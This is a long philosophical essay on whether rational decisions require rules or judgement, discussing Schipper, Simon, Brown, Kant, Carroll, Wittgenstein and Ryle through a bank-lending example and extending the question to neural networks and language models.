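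Reflection often starts with a "borderline experience", in which people reach the limits of their usual way of thinking or acting. Schipper's business example is Nike, which faced protests, student boycotts and lawsuits over sweatshops in the 1990s and eventually formed a new view of its business. He considers reflection so basic that he calls an organisation without it "not rational enough".

He admits that reflection can fail too, by narrowing to one of its kinds or becoming needlessly confused, but he gives no procedure for telling when it has succeeded. The closest he comes to a standard is in *Rethinking Efficiency*, which appeals to the purpose of a practice. That appeal is enough to condemn a school that improves its rank by hiding its weakest pupils, but it helps less when parents and ministers disagree about what schools are for.

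### Whether Simon reduced reason to choosing means

Schipper accuses Simon of recognising only means-end rationality, and thinks this view damages the practice of rationality. In *Rethinking Efficiency* he contrasts Simon's picture of reason as a mercenary with Aristotle's view that someone who finds good means to a bad end is merely clever, and that wisdom requires a good end.

The accusation is accurate about what Simon wrote. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes him as holding that reason can operate only after it has been given values and facts, and that any attempt to justify these by logic leads only to further assumed values and facts. But he says this of facts as much as of values, and he plainly didn't think that facts were beyond criticism. In a passage reproduced in IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One’s Thinking* (2022), he suggests reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf*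 as if preparing for a debate, and expects most readers to dispute many of its supposed facts. He defined reason narrowly but still had plenty to say about the rest of human thinking, and he recommends the exercise because it shows how little reasoning can do on its own and how facts, values and emotions interact.

The two men also agree that people can criticise one goal as a poor means to another. They disagree about ultimate ends, and about which costs to count. Schipper has a good argument about costs. To call a method efficient, one must already have decided which sacrifices matter, and one cannot decide that by calculating efficiency. His example is the hybrid car, which uses less energy than an ordinary one but is also quieter, and so more dangerous to people in city streets. Whether the car is efficient depends partly on whether that danger counts as a cost.

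Simon could reply that the danger belongs among the values that people supply before they start to reason. He and Schipper would then agree that means-end calculation can't settle the matter, and would differ only on whether settling it should be called "rational". That is partly a dispute about a word, which Schipper uses in its loose sense. Still, his wider usage lets us say that the bank's directors decide better if they talk to borrowers who have defaulted, and compare the harm with other harms the bank already counts, than if they adopt the first figure somebody mentions. On Simon's usage, both choices lie outside reason unless the figure serves some further goal. *Be rational! But what does it mean?*, a history of the idea of rationality in management thought, also argues that values and rationality are closely related and not simply opposites. But Schipper doesn't show that relational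 reasoning can resolve a conflict between ultimate values, and careful directors might still disagree.

The criticism also does not weaken Simon's case against calculating expected utility. The man selling his house can set his price by a formula or by his feel for the market. Either way, he is choosing means to an end. Extending reason to cover ends does not show that anyone can choose means rationally without a rule.

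### Writing the rules

Schipper connects the two models by claiming that rules "do not come out of the blue" and that designing them takes, among other things, judgement. He gives little argument for this, but one of his examples supports it. Football's rule-makers wanted a livelier game, so they banned goalkeepers from handling a ball that a teammate had kicked back to them. Liveliness is a maxim, and it did not require this particular rule, because the rule-makers could instead have banned all passes to the goalkeeper or cut the time he may hold the ball. They also left some judgement to the referee, who has to decide whether the teammate meant the ball to go to the goalkeeper.

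Some rules are produced more mechanically. For example, a statistical program can derive a credit-scoring formula from past loan records, though people still choose the records and the outcome to predict.

Even if Schipper is right about design, it does not follow that people should use judgement to make the final decision in each case. The people who draft a lending rule can take months, consult others and test it on thousands of old applications. A loan officer may have only twenty minutes, and she may happen to like the applicant. If the drafters have used their judgement well, that may be a reason to give the loan officer less discretion.

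## Why rules cannot settle which rules to use

Brown had already supplied an argument for Schipper's claim that writing rules takes judgement. In *Rationality* (1988), he held that nobody can choose rules, or even apply them, by rules alone, because any further rule brought in to settle the matter would need another to support it. Parts of the argument are much older, and Brown's critics disagree with him about how much it proves.

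### The classical model and its three conditions

Brown aimed the argument at the classical model of rationality. Siegel's *Rationality And Judgment* lists the three conditions that Brown finds in that model. Universality means that a given body of evidence makes the same conclusion rational for everybody. Necessity means that the conclusion follows necessarily from that evidence. The third condition is that the conclusion must conform to appropriate rules and rest on them. A clerk who works out a tax bill from the official tables meets all three conditions. A clerk who guesses the right sum fails the third, because her answer agrees with the tables but isn't based on them.

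Healy (1993), in *Rationality, Judgment, and Critical Inquiry*, a largely sympathetic critique of Brown's book, credits the model with trying to make rationality public and objective. Brown objects that the third condition can never be fully met.

### What a rule-follower has to settle

According to Healy's account of the book, a person who wants to decide by rules needs a goal, a starting point, a choice among rival rules, and a way of applying the chosen rule correctly. Brown finds the same problem with each of these requirements.

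The bank's rule of lending only when the chance of default is below 10% serves the goal of profit. If a director asks whether profit is the right goal, her colleagues can't answer by citing the rule, since their only defence of it is that it produces profit. They could cite a rule for choosing goals, but she could then ask whether that rule is the right one.

A rule starts from evidence, such as the bank's loan records, and somebody has to justify relying on that evidence. Brown traces this worry back to Plato's *Theaetetus*. Philosophers have often tried to end the search for justification with self-evident truths. Brown replies that human beings are natural creatures with no infallible power to recognise self-evident truths or rules. Even logicians disagree about basic rules. Intuitionists, for example, do not accept that a statement is true merely because its denial is false.

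Choosing between rival rules requires a higher rule, and there may be rival higher rules too. Richard Reiner, another critic, held that judgements need only conform to rules and that what matters is which rules people pick. Brown answers that this does not settle how to pick them.

People can misuse a good rule. Physics students can easily write down Newton's laws, but find it much harder to apply them to a particular problem. If they had a rule for applying the laws, they could misuse that too.

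So at each of the four points the person can appeal to another rule, which raises the same question, or stop without one, which looks arbitrary. Self-evidence would offer a way out if anyone could detect it.

### Two ways to time a fall

Brown's example of rival rules is the choice between Galileo's and Newton's methods for calculating how long a body takes to fall. Both are algorithms. Galileo's method treats the acceleration *g* as constant, at about 9.81 metres per second per second, so that a body dropped from height *h* lands after

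$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

In Newton's theory, gravity is slightly weaker higher up, so a fall takes a little longer than Galileo's method predicts. For a 20-metre drop with no air, both methods give 2.02 seconds, differing by about five millionths of a second. For a 100-kilometre drop, again with no air, Galileo's method gives 142.8 seconds and Newton's gives 144.7.

Brown says that the choice between the two methods depends on the purpose, the precision wanted and the precision anyone can achieve. A higher rule could cover much of this by requiring Newton's method whenever the two answers differ by more than an acceptable error, but someone still has to decide what error is acceptable. Someone else may prefer a rule of always using the most accurate theory, which would exclude Newton's method too, because both methods are approximate according to relativity.

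The example is mild because a safety code might fix the acceptable error, and most engineers would ask for no further justification. Brown argues that, on the classical model, stopping there would be rational only if a further rule justified the code. He doesn't claim that people keep asking forever.

### Kant and Carroll on applying a rule

Kant had already made the argument about application in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defines judgement as the power to tell whether a case falls under a rule. Logic could give general instructions for doing this only by adding another rule, and applying that rule would again require judgement. Kant concludes that people can practise judgement but cannot be taught it. A physician, judge or ruler may know excellent rules well enough to teach them and still apply them badly, from lack of talent or of training on examples.

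This helps to explain why medical students spend so much time with patients after learning the textbook. Kant values examples because they sharpen judgement, and calls them its "go-cart", a frame that supports a child learning to walk. He also warns that they can accustom people to using rules as mere formulas. He makes an exception to the argument for a few basic concepts, such as cause, because he thought philosophy could specify in advance the cases to which they apply.

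In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Carroll produces a regress from a clear case, unlike the obscure ones that a physician may misjudge. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants this and has Achilles write it down as a third premise, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs him to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion is true. The same thing happens with each new premise, and months later the Tortoise counts 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

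Carroll separates accepting a rule from using it. Each time Achilles writes the rule of inference down as a premise, the Tortoise has one more statement to reason from but still has not done any reasoning. Similarly, a loan officer may accept that the bank refuses everyone at or above 10% and that this applicant is at 14%, and still not refuse him. Adding a line to her manual telling her to apply the rules that cover a case would not help, because she would have to apply that line too. Carroll left his readers to work out the moral. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the piece received no replies in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

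### Wittgenstein and Ryle on practice

Achilles and the Tortoise agree about what the rule means, but in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who understands a rule differently from his teacher. The pupil has learned to add 2 and has passed tests on numbers up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and sincerely believes he is going on in the same way. He seems to have understood the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000". All his earlier answers fit that reading as well as the usual one. The teacher can offer an interpretation of the rule, but the pupil could misread that too.

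If any action can be interpreted as following a rule, it can also be interpreted as breaking it, and "following the rule" no longer means anything. Wittgenstein thinks this problem rests on a misunderstanding, because there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and people show it in what they do. Walkers follow a signpost because they have been trained to and belong to a community that regularly uses signposts. A walker who is repeatedly asked to justify this will run out of reasons and can only reply, "This is simply what I do."

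Wittgenstein therefore adds that the regress ends in training and custom. He doesn't think a special insight guides each step. He also denies that people must answer every doubt a philosopher can imagine. We can imagine someone who checks for an abyss behind his front door each time he goes out, but that doesn't make the rest of us doubt the ground there. A rule needs further explanation only where someone would otherwise misunderstand it.

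Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that a regress follows from the view that any act is intelligent only if the person first considers some truth or instruction about how to do it. Considering an instruction is itself an act that people can do intelligently or stupidly, so on this view they would first have to consider how to do that, and so on, and no intelligent act could begin. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim suits the position or how to use it.

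Ryle's answer to Carroll's puzzle is that knowing a rule of inference means being able to reason in accordance with it, not knowing an extra fact. He also reverses the usual order by putting practice before rules. People cooked before Mrs Beeton wrote recipes and argued before Aristotle wrote logic, and both drew their rules from what competent people already did. "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," he writes. This is plausible for cooking and arguing but less so for a tax code, which nobody practised before the legislature wrote it, although clerks still had to be able to read and add in order to apply it.

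Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), warns against turning Ryle's contrast into a theory of two kinds of mental state. Her puppy knows how to sit on command and knows that he should, which in ordinary speech mean the same thing. Ryle meant to contrast acting on instructions that one has considered with acting intelligently without considering any. He needs only the modest conclusion that at least some skills must work without instructions. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, infers this from the observation that someone following printed instructions must already know such things as what a screwdriver is and how to use it.

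### Does balancing a chequebook take judgement?

Healy draws a much stronger conclusion from Brown's own argument, that judgement underlies every use of a rule, even in balancing a chequebook or differentiating a function. Someone balancing a chequebook also needs to have the right rules and apply them correctly. She doesn't notice the judgement involved because the task is so familiar, but Healy holds that familiarity makes no difference to the logic.

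Brown replies that it would be extremely wasteful to reconsider whether arithmetic is appropriate every time he balances his chequebook. Judgement takes time and expertise, and people are short of both, so they mostly rely on procedures they adopted earlier or picked up from their society. They start to reflect when a procedure fails. If his car won't start, he may try to work out why, or he may already have a practice of calling the garage because he knows he understands little about cars. He grants that such procedures depend on judgement, but he needn't exercise his own judgement each time he uses them.

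Brown denies that someone following a routine must at least judge that it fits the situation, because people recognise many standard cases without exercising judgement. He adds that if every cognitive decision counted as a judgement, the word would lose much of its content, and the claim that people can learn to exercise judgement would become a tautology.

Part of this dispute is about the word "judgement". In Kant's sense, seeing that a case falls under a rule is judgement however easy it is, so Healy is right. In Brown's sense, judgement requires expertise in a field, and someone who subtracts an $80 cheque from a $500 balance needs only ordinary schooling. Brown's usage is better for comparing a clerk with a doctor, because on Healy's usage both exercise judgement all day. Balancing a chequebook can occasionally require judgement even in Brown's sense. If the bank statement shows an unfamiliar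 payment of $60, it may be a fraud or a forgotten purchase, and the owner can't work out which by arithmetic.

However, Brown's reply weakens the regress argument for judgement. If people can recognise standard cases without judgement, something other than judgement can end the regress of application. Ryle distinguishes drill, which teaches a recruit to slope arms without thinking, from training, which teaches him to read a map and correct his own mistakes. Someone may need only drill to apply a simple rule. The regress therefore gives Brown a reason to look for an ability that doesn't consist in following further rules, but it doesn't prove that this ability is always expert judgement.

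### Defending rules one challenge at a time

Brown holds that the classical model needs self-evident principles and rules, because otherwise justification would never end. Siegel agrees with Brown that the foundations philosophers have offered are defective, but denies that a rule-centred view of rationality needs foundations. On Siegel's view, any belief may be mistaken, including beliefs about which rules are good, and anyone can ask for reasons for any belief. This needn't lead to a vicious regress, because people can in principle meet each demand for reasons as it comes.

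If an applicant challenges the bank's 10% cutoff, for example, the bank can point to what it gains on a good loan and loses on a bad one. If the applicant then challenges the figure for losses, the bank can show what past defaults cost, and if they doubt those records, it can have them audited. The bank never needs a rule that is beyond challenge. Brown similarly calls judgements fallible and open to reconsideration. If he accepts judgements whose justification is unfinished, he can't consistently reject rules for the same reason.

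Siegel's objection therefore succeeds against the demand for foundations, but it relies heavily on the words "in principle". In practice, the bank may run out of answers, or defend two rules by citing each in support of the other. Some of its answers may also not be rules. For instance, if the directors have counted the harm that a default does to the borrower, they will have to explain how they weighed it.

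The objection doesn't help with application. The officer can leave the defence of the cutoff until somebody complains, but she must apply the cutoff before there is a decision to complain about. Carroll's Achilles would gain nothing by promising to defend each premise later. Siegel concedes this point. He says that it takes judgement to tell whether a rule applies to a case, and so he rejects the classical model as Brown describes it and proposes a theory with both rules and judgement. (He also argues that evaluating judgements leads back to rules, which is a separate matter.)

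### What can stop the regress

If people could use a rule only after using a second rule to choose it and a third to apply it, and the same held for those rules, they could never use any rule. This regress refutes the strict form of the classical model. It doesn't show that rules are unreliable, or that people who follow them are less rational than people who don't.

It also doesn't establish that people stop rationally. Brown points out that they do stop, but that every stopping point might still rest on personal whim or groundless convention. He proposes that an expert's judgement gives people a fallible reason to take a suggestion seriously, which they wouldn't have if they had picked the same suggestion at random. For simple rules, shared training may be enough. Sometimes an arbitrary choice does no harm. A country can choose either side of the road to drive on, provided everybody keeps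 to it, but a bank that chose its borrowers by tossing a coin could not defend itself in that way.

The regress also doesn't settle who should exercise judgement or when, so a bank could leave nearly all of it to the people who write its rules. An officer who wants to override the 14% estimate therefore needs a reason specific to the case, such as the applicant's parental leave. She can't defend the override by pointing out that all rules depend on something besides rules, because that is equally true when she should follow the rules.

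## Whether judgement is rule-following without awareness

A loan officer who overrides the 14% estimate may be unable to state any rule for doing so, but she might still have followed one without noticing. Brown regarded this as the dominant view of expert judgement in 1994. If it is true, expert judgement is no alternative to deciding by rules, and researchers should try to uncover the rules and write them down.

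### Following a rule and conforming to one

Brown had already distinguished following a rule from conforming to one in his 1988 book, in a passage that Reiner quotes in *The Rationality of Authority* (1994). A falling stone accelerates in inverse proportion to the square of its distance from the earth's centre. The stone conforms to this rule, because the rule describes its motion accurately, but it doesn't follow the rule. Brown wrote that to follow a rule, a person must be aware of it and consciously use it to guide their behaviour. A driver who reads a friend's directions at each corner follows them, while a neighbour who takes the same streets out of habit, without ever having seen the directions, only conforms to them.

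The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar distinction in a dispute with the linguist Noam Chomsky. For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, and guides behaviour if the person knows the rule and it helps cause what she does. Two grammar books with different rules may both fit everything English speakers say, but each guides only the pupils who learned from it. Chomsky thought that rules could also guide people who can't state them. *Linguistics is not Psychology* (2022) quotes him as saying that people have a system of "mentally-represented rules", from which facts about their language follow. King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky didn't answer Quine's criticisms, contrary to the general view.

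Chomsky's speakers are an intermediate case between the stone and the driver, since they use rules without being aware of them. Brown's 1988 definition doesn't count this as rule-following, because it requires awareness of the rule. But we can't learn how the officer's mind works from a definition, and in 1994 Brown treated unconscious rule-following as a theory that needs evidence like any other.

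### Reiner's argument from finite minds

Reiner accepts that judgement can't be reduced to following rules, because of the regress, but argues that it must still conform to rules. If an expert's behaviour fitted no finite set of rules, even rules that include probabilities, it would be infinitely complex, and no finite agent could produce it. Since some experts judge better than others, Reiner concludes that the useful question is which rules it is best to conform to.

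Reiner accuses Brown and Healy of treating judgement as a "black box". People learn a skill from a limited range of examples, so it may fail outside that range, and an expert who can't state what she knows can't say where her skill stops being reliable. For example, an officer who learned her trade among farmers with seasonal incomes may misjudge office workers without realising that her experience no longer applies. Reiner thinks people who rely on skills they never examine can become dogmatic, and that they would do better to find out where each skill fails and change it there.

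Brown replies that any finite body of behaviour fits many rules, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which of them is appropriate. The answers of Wittgenstein's pupil, who was told to add 2, also fit many rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) sets out the philosopher Saul Kripke's version, in which someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 may have been using an operation that gives 5 for anything larger.

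The same thing can happen with loans. A loan officer might have overridden the model for every applicant whose parental leave had just ended, and for nobody else. She may conform to a rule about parental leave, or to a broader rule about any temporary loss of income. If the next applicant has just returned to work after a broken leg, the two rules give different answers. Even if she tells us how she would decide, we still have to ask whether that would be the right decision.

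But Reiner never claimed that the record settles this. He wants to study which rules work best for which people, and a bank could do so by comparing the two rules on thousands of old loans. Brown has no reason to object, since he counts the discovery of a new algorithm as progress. But Brown asks how the bank picks the rules to compare and decides what counts as working, and Reiner doesn't answer that. Reiner is right that dogmatism is a danger, but it isn't peculiar to judgement. A bank that never rechecks its written rules is also dogmatic, and Brown says that judgements are open to revision.

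### Brown's case against unconscious rules

Brown first asks what could be following the rules. An unconscious mind would bring back the old puzzles about how minds relate to brains, and add new ones about how the unconscious mind relates to the conscious one. The brain is a better candidate, but people don't normally say that physical systems follow rules. Brown rejects the computer as a counterexample. Entering a program, he says, only puts the circuits into a starting state, much as someone might "program" a rock to hit the floor at sixteen feet per second by dropping it from four feet.

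The comparison leaves out the fact that a bank's computer stores the 10% cutoff in its memory, whereas the rock has no stored law of gravity. Changing the stored cutoff to 12% changes which loans the computer approves. The cutoff therefore helps cause what the computer does, which is part of what Quine meant by guiding, although the computer needn't be aware of anything. Brains might store rules in a similar way, and Brown's argument doesn't rule this out.

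Unconscious rules would also bring back the regress, because someone who follows a rule unconsciously may be following a bad one. If the rules are built into the brain, people may be unable to change them. Evolution could have selected good rules, but only for the conditions in which humans evolved. People have since mapped Venus by radar and developed mathematics with no apparent connection to survival, and Brown doubts that a fixed set of rules could explain such flexibility.

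This argument is weaker than it looks. A built-in rule needs no second rule to apply it, any more than a thermostat does, so the regress of rules for applying rules stops there. The built-in rule may still be bad, but a brain that works without rules has the same problem, since training can instil bad habits. Flexibility is also compatible with fixed rules, because a few fixed rules for learning could produce abilities that evolution never selected for.

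Finally, Brown argues that if physicists improved by collecting more special rules for applying Newton's laws, they should slow down because they would have more rules to search each time, yet they get faster. Researchers in artificial intelligence who tried to model human thought with large systems of rules did run into slow searches, and their systems were also inflexible and learned badly from experience.

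However, the slowness comes from checking rules one at a time. A program that keeps a million rules sorted can find the one it needs in about twenty comparisons, because each comparison halves the number left. Doubling the number of rules adds only one more comparison. Practice may also reduce the need to search. Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, describes experts as following tacit rules, and says that with repetition they deliberate less, consider fewer options and have attention to spare.

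Brown's point about new cases is stronger. Physicists apply Newton's laws to situations with features they have never met, so they can't already have a special rule for each. If they invent a rule on the spot, they do so without following an existing one. Langlois's account doesn't help much here, since he says experts typically follow tacit rules in routine situations. A defender could reply that broad rules learned from old cases also cover new ones, but a rule broad enough to fit every unforeseen problem would take considerable skill to apply.

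The three arguments leave unconscious rule-following possible but without much evidence in its favour. Asking experts how they think won't supply that evidence, because an expert who reports using no rule may have used none or may have used one without being aware of it. In *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, Dreyfus (1981) asks readers to check his account of expertise against their own experience of skills such as driving and chess, so the same problem limits what one can conclude from it. He argues that formal models capture how beginners think, and that experienced managers replace this way of thinking with a quite different and better kind of understanding. Brown finds much of interest in later work by Stuart Dreyfus and his brother Hubert, but objects that it covers only how learners acquire a skill that already exists, whereas nobody taught Galileo to use a telescope.

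### Neural networks as evidence

To offer an alternative to the theory of unconscious rules, Brown needed an example of a physical system that learns to make sensible decisions without such rules. He found one in neural networks, which he began reading about only after finishing the 1988 book. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Its trainers show it examples and adjust the connections slightly whenever it gives a wrong answer.

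Suppose a single unit predicts repayment whenever an applicant's score is above zero. A high income adds 0.5 to the score and a missed payment subtracts 0.2. An applicant with both scores 0.3, so the unit predicts repayment, but he defaulted. The trainer lowers both weights by 0.1, to 0.4 and −0.3. The score is now 0.1, so the prediction is still wrong, and the trainer lowers both weights again, to 0.3 and −0.4. The score becomes −0.1 and the unit predicts default. It now behaves as if it had a rule that a missed payment outweighs a high income, although nobody gave it that rule.

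Brown adds that networks resemble brains more closely than ordinary computers do. They are good at recognising patterns, and when damaged they tend to become vaguer rather than simply lose single items of information. He concludes that a physical system can learn to perform tasks coherently "without having to follow some set of rules", and that human experts may work in the same way. This answers the charge that he had invented an ability to suit his theory, because it shows that such a system is possible, but it doesn't show that the loan officer's brain works this way.

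Brown goes too far in saying that networks learn without the guidance of rules. Lowering both numbers by 0.1 after a certain kind of mistake is an exact rule, though it is a rule for learning and contains nothing about loans.

Brown also saw no good reason to think that a trained network had extracted rules from its examples. Researchers can now check this by examining the network's internal workings. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on clock-face addition, where 9 + 5 = 2. Networks of different designs had all learned versions of one abstract algorithm, which is close to the rule extraction Brown doubted.

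Other networks have learned less tidy methods. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven fairly small language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The correct rule is to convert both to the same unit and compare, but the models seemed mainly to combine two cruder cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger. These cues conflict in the example. When two metric lengths were nearly equal, the true difference explained about 2% of the variation in one model's preferences, while the direction of the two cues explained 76%. When the researchers altered the model's internal signals for the cues, its answers shifted accordingly. Studies of ordinary arithmetic have found something similar. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), many specialised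 units each respond to particular patterns in the numbers, and disabling them ruins a model's arithmetic while leaving many of its other abilities comparatively intact.

These findings show that a network can acquire rules, good or crude, that nobody stated, and that these rules help cause its answers. They don't show that networks work without rules, because even "the bigger number is probably the bigger length" is a rule of thumb. The findings make unconscious rule-following in people more plausible than Brown allowed. But they don't support replacing the officer with a short list of instructions, because thousands of small cues may guide her.

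### Where learned models belong

Schipper lists artificial intelligence systems as examples of algorithmic rationality. This label fits a program whose developers wrote out its decision rules, but a language model is harder to classify. To produce each word or part of a word, it turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers to get a probability for each possible continuation. A patient clerk could do this calculation on paper in a fixed number of steps, so it is an algorithm in the strict sense. But the clerk would find no instruction about loans or parental leave among the numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that such models learn their own strategies during training, and that these are inscrutable to the developers.

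| | Tax decision tree | Language model | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rules of decision | Yes | Only those in its instructions | Some |
| Same output for same input | Yes | Often | Often |
| Sensitivity to the single case | Listed variables only | Anything in the text it receives | Anything she notices |
| Answerability for reasons | Officials can cite the rule | It can write reasons, but others answer for the decision | She answers to the bank |

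Exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a language model will give the same answer every time. The software usually picks each word partly at random, and even with that randomness turned off, small differences in how the hardware rounds its sums can change which word it picks when the options are nearly tied. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a study in which older models often gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question with randomness turned off, some of them on up to half the questions.

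A model can also answer uniformly where the law is flexible. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case about a car accident that an earlier experiment had put to 61 American federal judges. The question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped the victim's award for pain and suffering at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which allowed the full $750,000. Some versions of the case imposed a strict rule, to use the law of the place where the accident happened. Others used a flexible test, under which whichever state is most closely connected with the dispute supplies the law. The original experimenters took this to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Posner and Saran point out that the flexible test permits other answers, so some of the judges may simply have "exercised judgment differently".

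Such uniformity doesn't show whether the model was following strict rules or weighing the considerations afresh each time. Schipper would expect it from strict rules, but fresh weighing may also produce the same answer 200 times if the case isn't close.

The language model is much closer to the officer than to the decision tree in its sensitivity to the single case. Unlike the bank's scoring model, it can read about the parental leave in the applicant's letter. It can't notice what the letter leaves out, though it can ask questions.

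It can also give reasons. In Posner and Saran's earlier *Judge AI* (2026), an OpenAI model's explanations of its rulings in a war crimes case seemed about as clear and sophisticated as those of human participants. Written reasons may not be the real ones, whether a model or a person gives them. In the accident case, the judges applied the cap in 31% of their decisions, although the expected answers called for it in 46%, and Posner and Saran suspect that many found the cap unjust. Yet most of the written opinions didn't mention the cap's effect on the victim.

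Answerability involves more than giving reasons. Hill's *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) defines accountability as an obligation to account for one's conduct to people who can question and evaluate it. The bank can question the officer and discipline her if her answers are poor. It can question a model too, but the people who chose to use the model must answer for the result.

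Language models therefore fit neither of Schipper's types neatly. Their calculations are algorithmic, but the way they decide on loans is closer to his judgemental type, because they can consider unforeseen facts and weigh general criteria without a rule that determines the answer.

### Do current models exercise judgement?

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models don't exercise judgement because they only predict the next piece of text, have no values and have nothing to lose if they are wrong. But describing a decision as text prediction doesn't show that it is a bad assessment of the case, just as describing the officer's decision as nerve cells firing doesn't show that she failed to think. Having something at stake may make people more careful, but judgement in Brown's sense doesn't require it, since a retired officer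 can judge an old case well with nothing to lose.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) instead argues, following Wittgenstein, that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a shared practice in which others can correct and justify what one does. If so, models don't follow rules at all, consciously or otherwise, which counts as much against calling them algorithmic as against calling them judges. But people do correct models, both in training and in use. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports that agents trained by reward came to signal their own state consistently, as if by a rule that nobody had stated, and argues that the reward took the place of the shared practice. Critics can fairly object that these agents still can't justify their signals to anyone, but the objection is weaker against a language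 model that can defend its answer and withdraw it when someone points out a mistake.

It is hard to deny that current models exercise some judgement by Brown's definition, since they can reach reasonable decisions that no stated rule dictates. Brown used networks to show that judgement can arise in a physical system, so he can't easily exclude current models for being physical systems. He could say that they lack the expertise he requires, but whether they do depends on how well they perform in a given field.

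*Algorithms Don't Have A Future* (2024) objects that computations always depend on human judgement to connect them to real purposes. The officer also works towards a purpose that others chose, since the directors decided that the bank should lend for profit. But unlike a scoring formula, she can ask whether that purpose is good.

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, more usefully separates evaluation, organisational judgement and authorisation. (Jev is a model built to make cheap, structured decisions inside other software.) Evaluation is assessing something against a criterion. Organisational judgement is deciding which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation is deciding whether the grounds are good enough to commit the organisation. A model may correctly find that a loan application meets all the bank's criteria without establishing that those criteria are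 the right ones.

In the parental leave case, checking whether the applicant has returned to work is evaluation. Deciding whether the leave should count, and how to be fair to applicants who weren't asked about their leave, is judgement in Hill's sense. A language model can help with that too, by suggesting grounds the bank overlooked. Hill doesn't reserve judgement for people; he expects that automated systems may set some criteria themselves, and notes that human reviewers can be biased or overloaded. Authorisation depends on who has the right to commit the bank's money. The directors could let software approve every loan below a certain risk, but they would be authorising those loans in advance by setting the threshold.

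## What justifies a judgement made without rules

A bank that lets an officer or a language model decide without a rule still needs a way to tell whether the decision is reasonable. Brown argues that an expert's judgement gives other people a reason to take a proposal seriously, and that the expert can then turn the judgement into a rational belief by testing it.

### A skill that gives a reason

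Brown also compares how people learn judgement and physical skills. A physicist who understands how a bicycle stays upright but has never ridden one still has to practise, and children learn to ride without knowing any mechanics. Some people learn faster or go further than others. Brown finds the same pattern in thinking. Logic teachers never give students a rule for deciding whether to continue with a method or try something else. They set harder and harder exercises until the students no longer decide at random. Healy takes a similar case from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. A medical student looking at a chest X-ray for the first time can't pick out what matters in it. After some weeks of looking at different patients' X-rays, he stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs, and eventually scars and signs of disease.

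Brown requires knowledge of the case as well as expertise, so a loan officer with twenty years' experience who hasn't opened the applicant's file has only an opinion. A judgement that meets both conditions is a reason to investigate further, not proof.

Brown gives an example from his dispute with Reiner, who had written that he doubted whether the distinction between following a rule and conforming to one would hold up. Brown points out that Reiner stated a personal doubt without giving an argument. Brown still spent much of his paper answering it because Reiner knew the field. The same doubt from a beginning student would have carried less weight.

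It therefore matters who the experts are, and Brown admits that this can be hard to find out. Licensing helps with pilots and physicians, but a supposed expertise may not exist. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays, and several colleagues also reported seeing its effects. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, the experimenters went on reporting the effects.

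### Testing the judgement

Each judgement comes from one person, so it suffers from that person's limits. Brown notes that people lack relevant information, fail to see what their beliefs imply, overlook alternatives and grow too fond of their own ideas. He proposes testing judgements through observation, formal methods and criticism from other people, because the person making the judgement doesn't fully control these.

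Observation puts people in contact with things that don't depend on what they believe. Formal methods, such as arithmetic and logic, reveal consequences nobody had noticed. Brown's example is Russell's paradox. Many logicians had assumed that every condition defines a set. Bertrand Russell showed that this assumption was inconsistent by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Criticism helps because other people have different information and skills. Even Descartes, who thought a single mind could lay the foundations of knowledge, sent his *Meditations* to seven philosophers and published the book with their comments and his replies.

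None of these tests settles a question automatically. If an engineer calculates that a beam will hold and it cracks, she may have started from a false premise, made a slip in the calculation or misread the crack, and she has to decide which to check first. There is also no algorithm for deciding when she has tested enough. Brown concludes that she must use her judgement again at the end and take responsibility for the result. Her final judgement can draw on evidence and objections that she didn't have at the start, so the process need not be circular.

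### Robinson Crusoe and the majority

In 1988 Brown made criticism by other experts a condition of rationality. He wrote that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could exercise judgement but not achieve rationality. Healy objected that a scientist who works alone and forms her beliefs on the best available evidence is surely rational. In his view, others need only be able in principle to check her beliefs.

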